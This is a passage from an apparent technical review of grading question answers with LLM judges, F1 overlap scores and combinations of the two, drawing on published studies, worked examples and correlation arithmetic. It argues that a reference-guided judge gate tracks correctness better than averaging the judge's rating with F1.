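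Made-up answers also scored badly with a five-point judge in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). The 585 questions were about the world of a German role-playing game that language models know little about. Without access to the rulebooks, a large Qwen model often gave wrong answers that named real people or places from the game. The same model then judged the answers, using the reference answer and the relevant section of the book, and gave 490 of the 585 a 1.

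The prompt still matters when the judge has the correct answer. The judge in the LoCoMo audit had it, but its lenient instructions probably led it to accept vague answers.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Some judges reject an answer that matches the reference because they believe the reference is wrong. GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the answers that matched an unrelated false reference. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the reference gives the number of University of California schools as 126, when there are 10. The judges did almost as well as usual when the swapped reference agreed with what they already believed, which suggests that those beliefs caused the failures.

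Rejecting an absurd reference is arguably sensible, and a person might do the same. But when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, the judge may reject correct answers and accept wrong ones that match its error. Real disagreements between judge and reference are probably more like the plausible swaps, which most of the judges handled much better.

Newer reasoning models largely avoid the problem. GPT-5 accepted almost every answer that matched a false reference, and so did the version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason before answering. Changing the prompt was less effective. GPT-4o lost 37.3 percentage points of accuracy under unrelated swaps, and telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3 points, although it helped with plausible swaps.

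A judge that relies on the reference will repeat any mistake in it. Krumdick and colleagues edited their references to make them wrong and compared the results on questions that GPT-4o could answer. The judges' overall agreement with people was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. Agreement was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct, so a reference's accuracy matters more than who wrote it.

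Wrong references can be common. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Averaging the judge's rating with F1 doesn't protect against wrong references, because F1 also rewards answers that match them.

### Right answers that get rejected

Good judges that are shown a reference answer are more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. This was true of the judge in *Beyond Case Law*, where the human graders worked from the same official answers as the judge.

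In a harder test by Feng and colleagues, human graders looked up the facts themselves without seeing the reference answers. The yes-or-no judge rejected about 20% of the answers these graders marked right and accepted about 3% of those they marked wrong. The main reason for these errors was that the lists of reference answers were incomplete or wrong. About 30% of the sampled answers that the original dataset marked as wrong were in fact right.

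The 20% may be higher than it would be on an ordinary benchmark. The researchers chose answers partly by whether the dataset had marked them right or wrong. If they took equal numbers of each, the sample would contain unusually many right answers that are missing from the references.

They also built a grader that accepts answers matching the reference and checks the others against facts from Wikipedia. It marked right answers down much less, with an average error of 0.082 compared with 0.198 for the yes-or-no judge. But it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027, so the yes-or-no judge is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is the more serious mistake.

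*Judge's Verdict* reports better results for judges. Three experts graded each of 1,994 answers against a reference, and 54 models did the same task. The experts agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.80. Half of the models were close to or slightly above that level, with kappas from 0.75 to 0.81. GPT-4o scored 0.73, and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.005.

However, those experts used the same references as the judges. If a reference omitted a valid answer, experts and judges would both tend to reject it, and their agreement would count in the judge's favour. This may be why judges look better in *Judge's Verdict* than in the study where people checked the facts. A right answer that the reference omits will usually have a low F1 too, so both halves of the composite would be low.

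### Short answers and long ones

For short factual questions, it is almost always worth showing the judge the reference, as long as somebody has checked it. Long answers are harder, because two good answers to the same question can contain different facts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on both kinds of task. One used questions with a single correct answer, and the other used sentences from news summaries. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors the judge caught and the share of correct material it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5:

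| What the judge saw | Questions with one answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source material | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

The source material was background knowledge for the questions and the original article for the summaries. On the questions, the reference alone gave the best result, partly because the right answers in the test repeated the reference and were easy to recognise. Kumar and colleagues consider the share of wrong answers caught a fairer comparison, and the gap was smaller on that measure. The judge caught 85.0% of wrong answers with the background knowledge and 88.2% with the reference, so even with the reference it missed about one in eight.

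On the news summaries, the judge did worse when it was given a correct reference summary along with the article. It caught more of the wrong sentences (93% compared with 84%), but it also flagged 70% of the correct ones, up from 31%. Kumar and colleagues think this happened because a true sentence looks unsupported if the reference summary leaves out the fact it states. F1 penalises the same sentence for its extra words, so a composite could mark down a full and correct answer twice. This result comes from one judge and one set of summaries, and the judge was looking for errors rather than rating each summary overall.

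A judge of long answers therefore needs a way to check facts that the reference omits. Hauck and colleagues gave their judge the source so that it could tell correct extra details from invented ones. Their questions mostly had one answer, though, so their setup doesn't show whether having the source is enough to judge an essay or a summary. The judge's instructions should also make clear that an answer can be correct without covering the same points as the reference.

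People who use a judge to grade long answers can also test whether it rewards good writing. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has three judges grade each essay against a reference solution and takes the median score. The judges also grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. The solution to a different case is competent legal writing that doesn't answer the question, so a judge that gives it a high score isn't grading correctness.

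## Does adding F1 make the score track correctness better?

Adding F1 may help a little if the judge is weak, but giving it equal weight probably makes a good judge's scores less accurate. F1 agrees with human verdicts much less closely than judges do, and answer length alone can change it a lot. No published study seems to have checked an average of a judge's rating and F1 against human verdicts, so this assessment rests on how well each measure does alone, on arithmetic, and on tests of similar blends.

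### How closely F1 agrees with people

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared F1 and three judges with human verdicts on the same answers. They sampled 200 questions from four reading-comprehension benchmarks, including HotpotQA, and had eight language models answer each one. Two of the researchers marked the answers correct or incorrect. They dropped 39 questions because the reference answer was wrong, which left 1,288 answers. To compare F1 with yes-or-no verdicts, they counted an answer as correct if its F1 reached a cut-off:

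| Score | Average correlation with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.220 |
| F1, cut-off 0.8 | 0.237 |
| F1, cut-off 0.5 | 0.404 |
| F1, cut-off 0.3 | 0.451 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.750 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.847 |

Even with the most lenient cut-off, F1 did worse than the weakest judge. Stricter cut-offs lowered its correlation, which suggests that on these questions F1 mainly errs by marking correct answers wrong.

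Two answers from the study show why no cut-off works well. One question asks what profession two people shared, and the reference answer is "actor". A model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human grader marked wrong. Another question asks why a film director died, and the reference is "stroke". A model answered "Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke", which the grader marked right. After normalisation, each answer has eight words and shares one with its reference, so both have an F1 of 0.22.

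The first answer also shows how F1 could help. Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the three judges, wrongly accepted the list of professions, and averaging in the low F1 would lower that score. But it would lower the score of the right answer about the stroke by just as much.

A composite normally uses the raw F1 score rather than a pass or fail, so 0.451 is only a rough guide to what F1 contributes. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure without a cut-off. Five native speakers of Telugu, an Indian language, rated 400 answers to short factual questions on a scale of 1 to 5. F1's rank correlation with their average rating was 0.49, compared with 0.57 for the weakest of four LLM judges and 0.86 for the best. The judges' figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers revised the judging prompt to raise its correlation with human ratings.

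### What answer length does to F1

If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it once, F1 is 2/(*n* + 1). A correct answer therefore scores 1 with one word, 0.5 with three and 0.22 with eight. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* reports an F1 of 0.40 for "The country is Sweden", which counts all four words. The SQuAD script would remove "the" first and give the answer 0.5.

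Differences in length among right answers weaken the correlation between F1 and correctness, even if F1 never gives a wrong answer any credit. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, every reference is a single word, and no wrong answer contains it. If all the right answers are one word long, F1 correlates perfectly with correctness. If half of the right answers are eight words long instead, the correlation falls to 0.74.

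Changing the prompt can change the length of every answer at once. The same paper attributes the whole rise in F1 from 18.7% to 52.9% in its prompt comparison to length. Length probably explains most of the rise, but the paper gives no human or judge scores for those answers, so their correctness may have changed too.

These differences can alter how systems rank. The table below gives Ho and colleagues' results for five of their models on HotpotQA, with Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge. They did not calculate the average in the last column:

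| Model | F1 | Judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.9 | 88.7 | 80.8 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 55.0 | 91.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 56.9 | 82.4 | 69.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.1 | 84.6 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 | 75.5 | 53.9 |

The judge rates Qwen 2 72B highest, but the model's average is more than seven points below Gemma 2 9B's. The judge also rates Mixtral slightly above Qwen 2 7B, but Mixtral's average is 14 points lower. The judge is more believable than F1 here, because across the four benchmarks its verdicts on Qwen 2 72B's answers had a correlation of 0.793 with human verdicts, compared with 0.274 for F1.

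F1 works better when all the answers are short. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, used F1 instead of an LLM judge to decide whether two answers from the same model meant the same thing. They treated agreement among a model's answers as a sign of confidence, and measured how well that confidence separated the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

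Replacing the judge with F1 lowered the result by at most 0.019 on HotpotQA, where most answers are short names, but by as much as 0.149 on MS MARCO, where the answers are full sentences, probably because paraphrases share few words. Yu and colleagues also had to set the F1 cut-off by model family, at 0.5 for two and 0.8 for the third. Their test compares a model's answers with one another, not with a reference, but differences in wording cause the same problem either way.

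### Grading answers and ranking systems

F1 and similar scores look much better when researchers compare whole systems rather than individual answers, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about local knowledge, several overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of each system's correctness on text questions. Llama 3.3 70B, used as a judge, correlated above 0.95 in most conditions. On individual answers, judges beat every other kind of score, but their correlations were only about 0.6 to 0.8.

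An even simpler measure can rank systems well. In an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) graded nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions with a program that accepts any answer containing the text of a reference answer. The program's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's, but its agreement with people on individual answers, corrected for chance, was only 0.64.

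That result doesn't directly apply to F1 because the program, unlike F1, doesn't penalise long answers. The researchers also gave every model five example answers and told the chat models to answer just as briefly, so answer length probably varied less than usual.

Errors cancel out in a ranking only if they affect every system about equally. A system that writes longer answers gets a lower F1 on nearly every question, so adding more questions doesn't cancel the error. For example, Patel and Patel's memory system came first on the judge's rating and last on F1.

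### When does averaging help?

Averaging two imperfect scores can produce a better one if they make different mistakes. How much it helps depends on three correlations:

- *r*<sub>J</sub> is the judge's correlation with correctness.
- *r*<sub>F</sub> is F1's correlation with correctness.
- *r* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and F1.

Suppose both scores are standardised, meaning that each has been rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation of their average with correctness is then:

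(*r*<sub>J</sub> + *r*<sub>F</sub>) / √(2 + 2*r*)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the two scores' sum. It grows as *r* rises, so averaging helps less when F1 mostly duplicates the judge's rating.

The table below applies the formula to a weak judge with a correlation of 0.65 and a strong one with 0.85. F1's correlation is 0.45 throughout. These inputs are illustrative. The first three are close to Ho and colleagues' results, but they don't report *r*, so the table tries three values:

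| *r* | Weak judge (0.65), equal weights | Strong judge (0.85), equal weights | Strong judge, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.93 (69 to 31) |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.87 (79 to 21) |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.85 (96 to 4) |

If *r* is 0.3, averaging with equal weights raises the correlation with correctness from 0.65 to 0.68 for the weak judge but lowers it from 0.85 to 0.81 for the strong one. Giving the strong judge 79% of the weight would instead raise the correlation to 0.87. The best weights for the judge and F1 are in the ratio *r*<sub>J</sub> − *r* × *r*<sub>F</sub> to *r*<sub>F</sub> − *r* × *r*<sub>J</sub>, which is 0.715 to 0.195 for the strong judge.

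An equally weighted average tracks correctness better than the judge alone only if *r*<sub>F</sub> > (√(2 + 2*r*) − 1) × *r*<sub>J</sub>, where *r*<sub>F</sub> and *r*<sub>J</sub> are F1's and the judge's correlations with correctness and *r* is their correlation with each other. When *r* is 0.3, F1's correlation with correctness has to be at least 61% of the judge's. Adding an F1 with a correlation of 0.45 would therefore improve the score if the judge's correlation is below about 0.73 and worsen it if the judge's is higher. Of Ho and colleagues' three judges, only Mistral 7B is below 0.73.

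Setting *r* to 0.3 slightly favors averaging for the strong judge. If the judge and F1 made unrelated errors, *r* would equal *r*<sub>J</sub> × *r*<sub>F</sub>, which is 0.29 for the weak judge and 0.38 for the strong one. At 0.38, equal weights would lower the strong judge's correlation to 0.78, and the best weights would raise it only to 0.86.

Measured values of *r* depend heavily on the overlap score. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared several automatic scores with a judge's overall ratings of 4,500 model outputs. The correlation was 0.51 for ROUGE-L, which looks for words that occur in the same order in both texts, and 0.12 for BLEU-1. Neither score is F1, and air traffic instructions are unlike answers to factual questions, so these figures show only that 0.1 and 0.5 are both realistic values of *r*.

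### Do weak judges make the same mistakes as F1?

Averaging is supposed to help weak judges most, but some of them make mistakes similar to F1's. In one of Akkiraju and colleagues' examples, the reference gives the date of World Meteorological Day as "March twenty-three" and a model answers "March 23". Gemini rated the answer 5, but Gemma 3 12B, a smaller judge, rated it 1. In Telugu, the reference has three words and the answer has two, and they share only "March", so F1 is 0.4. Averaging Gemma's rating with F1 would still give this correct answer a low score.

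According to the paper, the open-weight judges systematically marked down right answers worded differently from the reference. If other weak judges do the same, *r* will be higher for them than if the errors were unrelated. At an *r* of 0.5, the weak judge in the table gets slightly worse, falling from 0.65 to 0.64. This may be less of a problem in English, which most judges handle better than Telugu.

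*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives some evidence by contrast that adding an overlap score could help. Three overlap scores correlated at 0.68 to 0.72 with people's blind grades of 45 legal solutions. Overlap also correlated negatively (−0.43 to −0.54) with the judge's grade minus the human grade, so the judge tended to be harsher relative to people the more a solution resembled the reference. Giving overlap some weight could correct for that.

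Other explanations are possible, though. If the judge's grades varied less than the human ones, the judge would look harsh on the best solutions, which also tend to overlap most with the reference. The human graders' rubric was also based on that reference solution, so it probably favoured answers that covered the same points in similar terms. And 45 solutions are too few to settle the question, particularly for short factual answers.

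### Why the raw scores matter

The formula assumes standardised scores, but most composites average raw ones, which gives more influence to whichever score varies more. For the same strong judge with an *r* of 0.3, if the standard deviation is 0.3 for F1 and 0.1 for the judge's converted ratings, an equally weighted raw average gives F1 three quarters of the influence. The correlation with correctness then falls from 0.85 to 0.64.

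A yes-or-no judge has the opposite effect. If it passes half of the answers and a pass counts as 1, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The same raw average would then have a correlation of about 0.85 with correctness, so adding F1 would make almost no difference. Two composites with the same formula can therefore track correctness very differently.

People can avoid this by fitting the weights to human ratings. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so in *AutoMetrics* with fewer than 100 ratings per task. They standardised every score and used a form of regression whose simplest version weights each score in proportion to its correlation with the human ratings. For the strong judge and F1, that rule would give weights of about 65 to 35 and a correlation of 0.86 when *r* is 0.3.

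Ryan and colleagues tested their method on five tasks with two judge models, and it matched human ratings better than a single judge did in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was travel planning with GPT-4o-mini, where Kendall's tau fell from 0.199 to −0.034. They also tested MetaMetrics, an older method that fits a combination of existing scores without writing new judge prompts. It did no better than a single judge on any task, and on two tasks its scores tended to fall as human ratings rose.

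Fitted weights can help, but they can fail when there are few human ratings to fit them to. We can learn little about F1 from these results because none of the tasks was factual question answering. *AutoMetrics* also writes 17 new judge prompts for each task, so much of its gain may have come from better judging.

### Testing a blend that has no judge

Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SMILE*, give the clearest test of mixing wording and meaning in question answering, although their score doesn't include a judge. It uses an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. The score has three parts:

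- 30% is the similarity in meaning between the whole answer and a full-sentence version of the reference. For example, a small language model expands "8" into "The conversion rate of an event is 8".
- 35% is whether the answer contains the exact text of the original reference.
- 35% is the similarity in meaning between the original reference and the closest phrase in the answer.

Four of the researchers rated 225 answers to questions about texts, images and videos, with 25 answers from each of nine benchmarks. The table shows how closely several scores matched their ratings, first with the original references and then with the full-sentence versions:

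| Score | Correlation with original references | Correlation with full-sentence references |
|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 0.761 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.683 | 0.784 |
| Whether the answer contains the reference | 0.590 | 0.161 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.441 | 0.283 |

SMILE did at least as well as GPT-4o and much better than overlap alone, but 25 answers per benchmark is a small sample. On one text benchmark, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.944 when the references changed. Most of the answers to the text questions, which GPT-4o also wrote, were right, so one or two verdicts could have caused much of that increase.

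In a larger test with about 10,000 answers, SMILE had a correlation of 0.816 and GPT-4o had 0.821. GPT-4o's prompt told it to extract a short answer first, which Kendre and colleagues found made judges worse. With a better prompt, GPT-4o would probably have been ahead of SMILE.

In tests by Kendre and colleagues, blending sentence similarity with keyword matching added little. The better of the two had a correlation of 0.782 alone, compared with 0.790 for the blend. On text questions, the better part scored 0.941 alone and the blend only 0.896. The weaker part scored just 0.249 there, and the formula predicts such a drop when a strong score is mixed with a much weaker one.

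The paper is inconsistent about which part was stronger. The row labels in its table imply it was sentence similarity, but according to the text it was keyword matching. A separate test supports the text, because results got worse as sentence similarity received more weight, so the labels are probably swapped. If so, the part that worked well looks for the reference's key words anywhere in the answer and, unlike F1, doesn't lower the score for extra words.

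### Contradictions that share the reference's words

Kendre and colleagues also found that when the references were full sentences, overlap scores gave too much credit to fluent answers that contradicted them. In one example, the reference and the answer disagree about whether a picture contains a bowl, but most of their other words match. Longer references also raised the scores of vague non-answers. The treaty example shows the same effect.

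Switching to full-sentence references reduced ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings from 0.603 to 0.042 on HotpotQA. But it raised the correlation from 0.001 to 0.518 on POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about pictures that the bowl example comes from. The original POPE scores were nearly useless because a one-word reference like "yes" has almost no overlap with a full-sentence answer, right or wrong.

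Longer references reduce F1's penalty for answering in a sentence, but they also give wrong answers more words to match. If a judge catches the contradiction, adding F1 restores some of the credit that the judge correctly withheld.

### Can F1 break ties between grades?

Judges often use only a few grades, so many answers get the same score. F1 varies more finely and could separate them. A study of spoken English shows that this can work. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, scored the fluency of 130 recordings of English learners. About 80 trained raters had also scored each recording.

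A score based mainly on pauses and speaking speed had a rank correlation of 0.764 with the average human rating. Ratings from a language model that read the transcript and some statistics about pauses reached 0.774, and blending the two gave 0.818. The language model used only about six different ratings and gave both speakers the same rating in 27% of pairs. The timing score varied continuously, and Uehara attributes most of the gain to the way it put tied speakers in roughly the right order. In support of this, blending the timing score with a weaker version of the language model's rating, which had a correlation of only 0.687 on its own, still gave 0.815.

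Judges in question answering have equally coarse scales; the one in *Judge's Verdict*, for example, can produce only five different scores. But fluency comes in degrees, while two right answers to a short factual question are equally correct. If both deserve a 5, they should tie, and F1 would break the tie in favour of the answer closer to the reference in length and wording.

F1 may be more useful for breaking ties at a 3, because a 3 can mean either an error or an omission. It would help only if the more accurate answers also tended to share more words with the reference, and the treaty example shows that they may not.

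Uehara's two scores were also almost equally good, which is when averaging helps most. If the blend used standardised scores and equal weights, the results imply that the two scores correlated at about 0.77. Averaging scores that similar helps only if the weaker one's correlation with the human ratings is at least 88% of the stronger one's. An F1 correlation of 0.45 is only 53% of a judge correlation of 0.85.

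In an equal-weight composite, F1 also does far more than break ties. When grades are divided by 5, as in Chang and Yasin's formula, F1 can override a one-grade difference unless it has less than one sixth of the total weight.

### Tests that come close

*ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can give complete lists of facts, comes closest to a human-checked combination of a judge and F1. It keeps F1's formula but counts list items instead of words, and a judge decides which items are correct. Human graders checked 3,313 items in 571 answers from three models. The judge-based F1 correlated at 0.965 with the F1 calculated from human verdicts. Some of that agreement is automatic, because both calculations use the same number of items in each list.

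On individual items, the judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.793, compared with 0.735 for ROUGE with a cut-off. The gap is small, probably because list items tend to be short. Unlike averaging, the method gives a wrong item no credit for sharing words with a right one unless the judge mistakenly accepts it.

Another approach is to show the judge other scores and let it weigh them. Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, gave GPT-4 measures of repetition and readability, along with ratings from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for this task. GPT-4's ratings then had a rank correlation of 0.501 with human ratings of how well the answers matched the reference, compared with 0.364 for ROUGE-2.

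That doesn't show that combining the scores helped, because the trained GPT-3.5 reached 0.511 without the extra scores and the paper has no result for GPT-4 without them. None of the extra scores measured word overlap with the reference.

Somebody could test the average directly with existing data. Ho and colleagues calculated F1 for the same 1,288 answers that people and judges had marked, and they have released their data and code. The test would average F1 with each judge's verdict and compare the result with the judge alone. Counting how many wrong answers each version accepts at a given cut-off would also be useful, because a higher correlation doesn't guarantee that this number will fall.

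## How should the two be combined when correctness matters most?

When correctness matters most, a judge given the reference answer should decide whether an answer passes, and F1 shouldn't override that decision. Replacing the average with another formula isn't enough, because some obvious replacements have the same flaw.

The table shows the results of applying five rules to the treaty example, with grades divided by 5 as before. The wrong sentence has an F1 of 0.857 and a grade of 2, while the right answer, "1783", has an F1 of 0.25 and a grade of 5.

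| Rule | Wrong sentence | "1783" | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.629 | 0.625 | Wrong |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.25 | Wrong |
| Geometric mean | 0.59 | 0.50 | Wrong |
| Maximum | 0.86 | 1.00 | Right |
| Gate: 1 if the grade is at least 4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Like the minimum, it stays low unless both numbers are fairly high, so a high F1 can't make up for a very low grade. But it also keeps the score low for "1783", whose F1 is low only because the answer is short. Under both rules, a right answer that shares no words with the reference, such as "Yes" in the Mac example, gets 0 whatever its grade.

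Rescaling the grade as (grade − 1)/4 helps a little. The two treaty answers then tie at 0.25 when the composite is the minimum of the rescaled grade and F1. When it is their geometric mean, the correct answer scores higher, 0.50 to 0.46.

Taking the maximum of the two scores ranks the answers correctly but still gives the wrong sentence 0.86. The sentence would get that score even if the judge had rated it 1, and it would outscore the correct answer, "1783", if the judge had rated that answer 4.

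The wrong sentence scores 0 only under the gate. But the gate depends entirely on the judge, so a wrong answer graded 4 scores 1. If passing answers got their average of F1 and grade instead of 1, a wrong sentence graded 4 would score 0.829, above the 0.625 for the correct answer "1783". Giving every passing answer a 1 means the wrong sentence can at most tie with the correct answer. Evaluators can still report F1 in a separate column.

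### When the maximum makes sense

Taking the maximum is safer with exact match than with F1. *QwenLong-L1* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about long documents, with a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference or a judge found the two equivalent, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the treaty sentence would get no credit for resembling the reference, so it could earn a reward only if the judge made a mistake.

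Wan and colleagues say that combining exact match with an LLM judge balances precision and recall. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many right ones, while the judge recognises right answers that are worded differently. However, the combination accepts an answer if either method does, so it accepts at least as many wrong answers as the judge would alone. Exact match helps by accepting right answers that the judge wrongly rejects.

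The judge's quality therefore matters a lot. Wan and colleagues used a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because they considered comparing two answers a relatively simple task. That may be optimistic, since Llama 3.1 8B, which is about five times as large, accepted 36.1% of plausible wrong answers in one of the tests described earlier, even with the correct reference in its prompt.

### When every measure has to be high

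A geometric mean suits cases where a failure on any one measure makes a system useless. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) used one in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* to rank eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. The overall score combines eight measures, covering correctness, legal references, length, tone and speed. An assistant that is always right but takes more than 100 seconds to answer gets 0 for speed, and therefore 0 overall.

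A geometric mean doesn't put correctness first. One anonymous entry met every correctness criterion on 80.6% of the questions in the easier of two modes, while a commercial assistant with built-in web search did so on 70.9%. The commercial assistant still ranked higher, with a geometric mean of about 71 compared with 65, because it was faster and less wordy. Including F1 in a geometric mean would similarly treat resemblance to the reference as essential, even though an answer can be correct without it.

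The study's measure of correctness is more useful here. Experts wrote up to five yes-or-no criteria for each question, and under strict scoring an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. In preliminary tests, the judge agreed better with the question writers when it checked criteria than when it compared an answer with a prose reference. A human reviewer later agreed with the judge in all 50 cases sampled, but only 35 of those concerned correctness, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%.

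Strict criteria can also reject reasonable answers. On one question, answers failed 45 of 48 judgments, and the criterion required a clear no rather than "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. A gate applies its criteria even when they reflect such a preference, so someone should read the answers it rejects most often.

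### Building a gate from separate ratings

Lenin and colleagues have a judge rate factual accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity separately as weak, adequate or strong. An answer passes their gate if its accuracy is strong and its completeness is at least adequate, regardless of its relevance and clarity ratings.

The table shows their results on questions about 20 European cities. Each row after the first is a different way of producing training data for the same small model. The ratings appear to run from 1 for weak to 3 for strong, and Lenin and colleagues did not calculate the average:

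| Training data | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity | Average | Answers counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.85 | 2.06 | 4.2% |
| EntiGraph | 1.39 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.88 | 2.12 | 0.8% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 1.54 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 2.96 | 2.26 | 7.9% |
| EmbGen | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.53 | 2.83 | 2.24 | 26.6% |
| InstructLab | 1.75 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 3.00 | 2.36 | 26.6% |

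Knowledge-Instruct has a slightly higher average than EmbGen, even though EmbGen's answers counted as correct more than three times as often. Knowledge-Instruct's average is higher mainly because its answers scored better on relevance and clarity. They also had more word overlap (BLEU-1 of 0.242 versus 0.165), so including overlap in the average would have widened its lead.

The gate includes a completeness condition because the factual accuracy rating covers only what an answer states. Without that condition, a vague answer that states nothing false could be rated strong and pass. GPT-5 gave all the ratings and nobody checked them by hand, so the table shows how much the rule matters but not whether the ratings were right. GPT-5 rated each answer ten times, which reduces random variation but not consistent mistakes.

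### Putting the judge inside F1

Another option is to keep F1's formula but count correct list items instead of shared words, as in *ListQA*, whose scores closely matched human grading. The method has four steps:

1. A program splits the reference list and the model's list into items.
2. The program measures the word overlap between every possible pair of items and finds the one-to-one pairing with the most overlap.
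3. A judge marks each pair as correct or incorrect. Any item the model listed that has no partner counts as incorrect.
4. Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall is the number of correct items divided by the length of the reference list.

Word overlap only determines which items the judge compares, and the pairing was correct 99.7% of the time. If a model gives a wrong date that resembles the right one, the program will probably pair the two, but the item gets no credit unless the judge accepts it.

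Judging one item at a time also makes the task easier. When a judge graded a whole list at once, its scores agreed poorly with human scores, apparently because it tended to accept any list that looked mostly plausible. When items were judged separately, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model ranked answers almost exactly as the usual 120-billion-parameter judge did.

For answers in prose, facts can take the place of list items. The reference in the Curie example contains two facts, the year and the field. The long right answer contains both, along with two claims that the reference lacks, about who awarded the prize and for which discovery. The wrong answer contains the right field, the wrong year and the claim about the discovery:

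| Answer | Word-level F1 | Precision over facts | Recall over facts | F1 over facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 0.43 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| Long and right | 0.41 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| Fluent and wrong | 0.74 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |

Counting facts ranks the answers correctly. But the wrong answer still gets partial credit, and the long right answer loses a third of its score for adding true information. If only fully correct answers should count, the rule can instead require an answer to include every fact in the reference and contradict none of them.

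Prose is harder to split into facts than a list is, because a model usually has to do the splitting and may miss or merge claims. Gharsallah and colleagues still found in their experiments that claim-by-claim checking tracked deliberate damage better than overall ratings did.

### Extracting the final answer first

Word overlap is less misleading when the response and the reference contain only the answer. Wan and colleagues told their model to end with "Therefore, the answer is" and its answer, which a program then extracted. In *Scalable RAG*, Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions from large document collections. They showed their judges only the question, the reference and the extracted answer, without saying which system had written it.

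Extraction works in the treaty example only if the reference is shortened too. Against the full reference sentence, the wrong answer "1873" has an F1 of 0, and the right answer "1783" has only 0.25. If the reference is just "1783", their F1 scores are 0 and 1. Even if the judge gives the wrong answer an undeserved 2, the equal-weight average is then 0.20 for the wrong answer and 1.00 for the right one.

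Even after extraction, a short wrong answer can earn F1 credit for sharing words with the right one, as "Harvard University" does when the answer is "Stanford University". Checking the extracted answer with exact match or a judge avoids giving credit for that overlap. Hasson and colleagues also have their judges credit a count only if the number matches exactly.

Extraction has two drawbacks. A program may find nothing to extract if a model ignores the required format, so evaluators should count those cases separately. The score also no longer reflects errors in the explanation. In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) score only the "answer head" so that length and reasoning have less influence. Under this rule, a model that gives the right year but invents a story about the negotiations could still get full marks.

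### Checking how often wrong answers pass

Anyone using a composite, a gate or a judge can test how often it accepts wrong answers:

1. Choose at least 100 questions and check their reference answers by hand.
2. Write a right answer to each question, using different wording and lengths.
3. Make minimal pairs by changing one fact, such as a date or name, in each right answer and in a copy of the reference.
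4. Write a vague answer that stays on topic but omits the fact the question asks for.
5. Score all the answers with the same prompt, formula and cut-off as in the real evaluation.

The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that pass. It is best to calculate the false acceptance rate separately for specific errors and vague answers, because the LoCoMo judge accepted vague answers far more often.

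The test may show that no cut-off works. Under the plain average, any cut-off low enough to accept "1783" (0.625) also accepts the wrong treaty sentence (0.629). With the judge's grade alone, any cut-off above 0.4 separates them.

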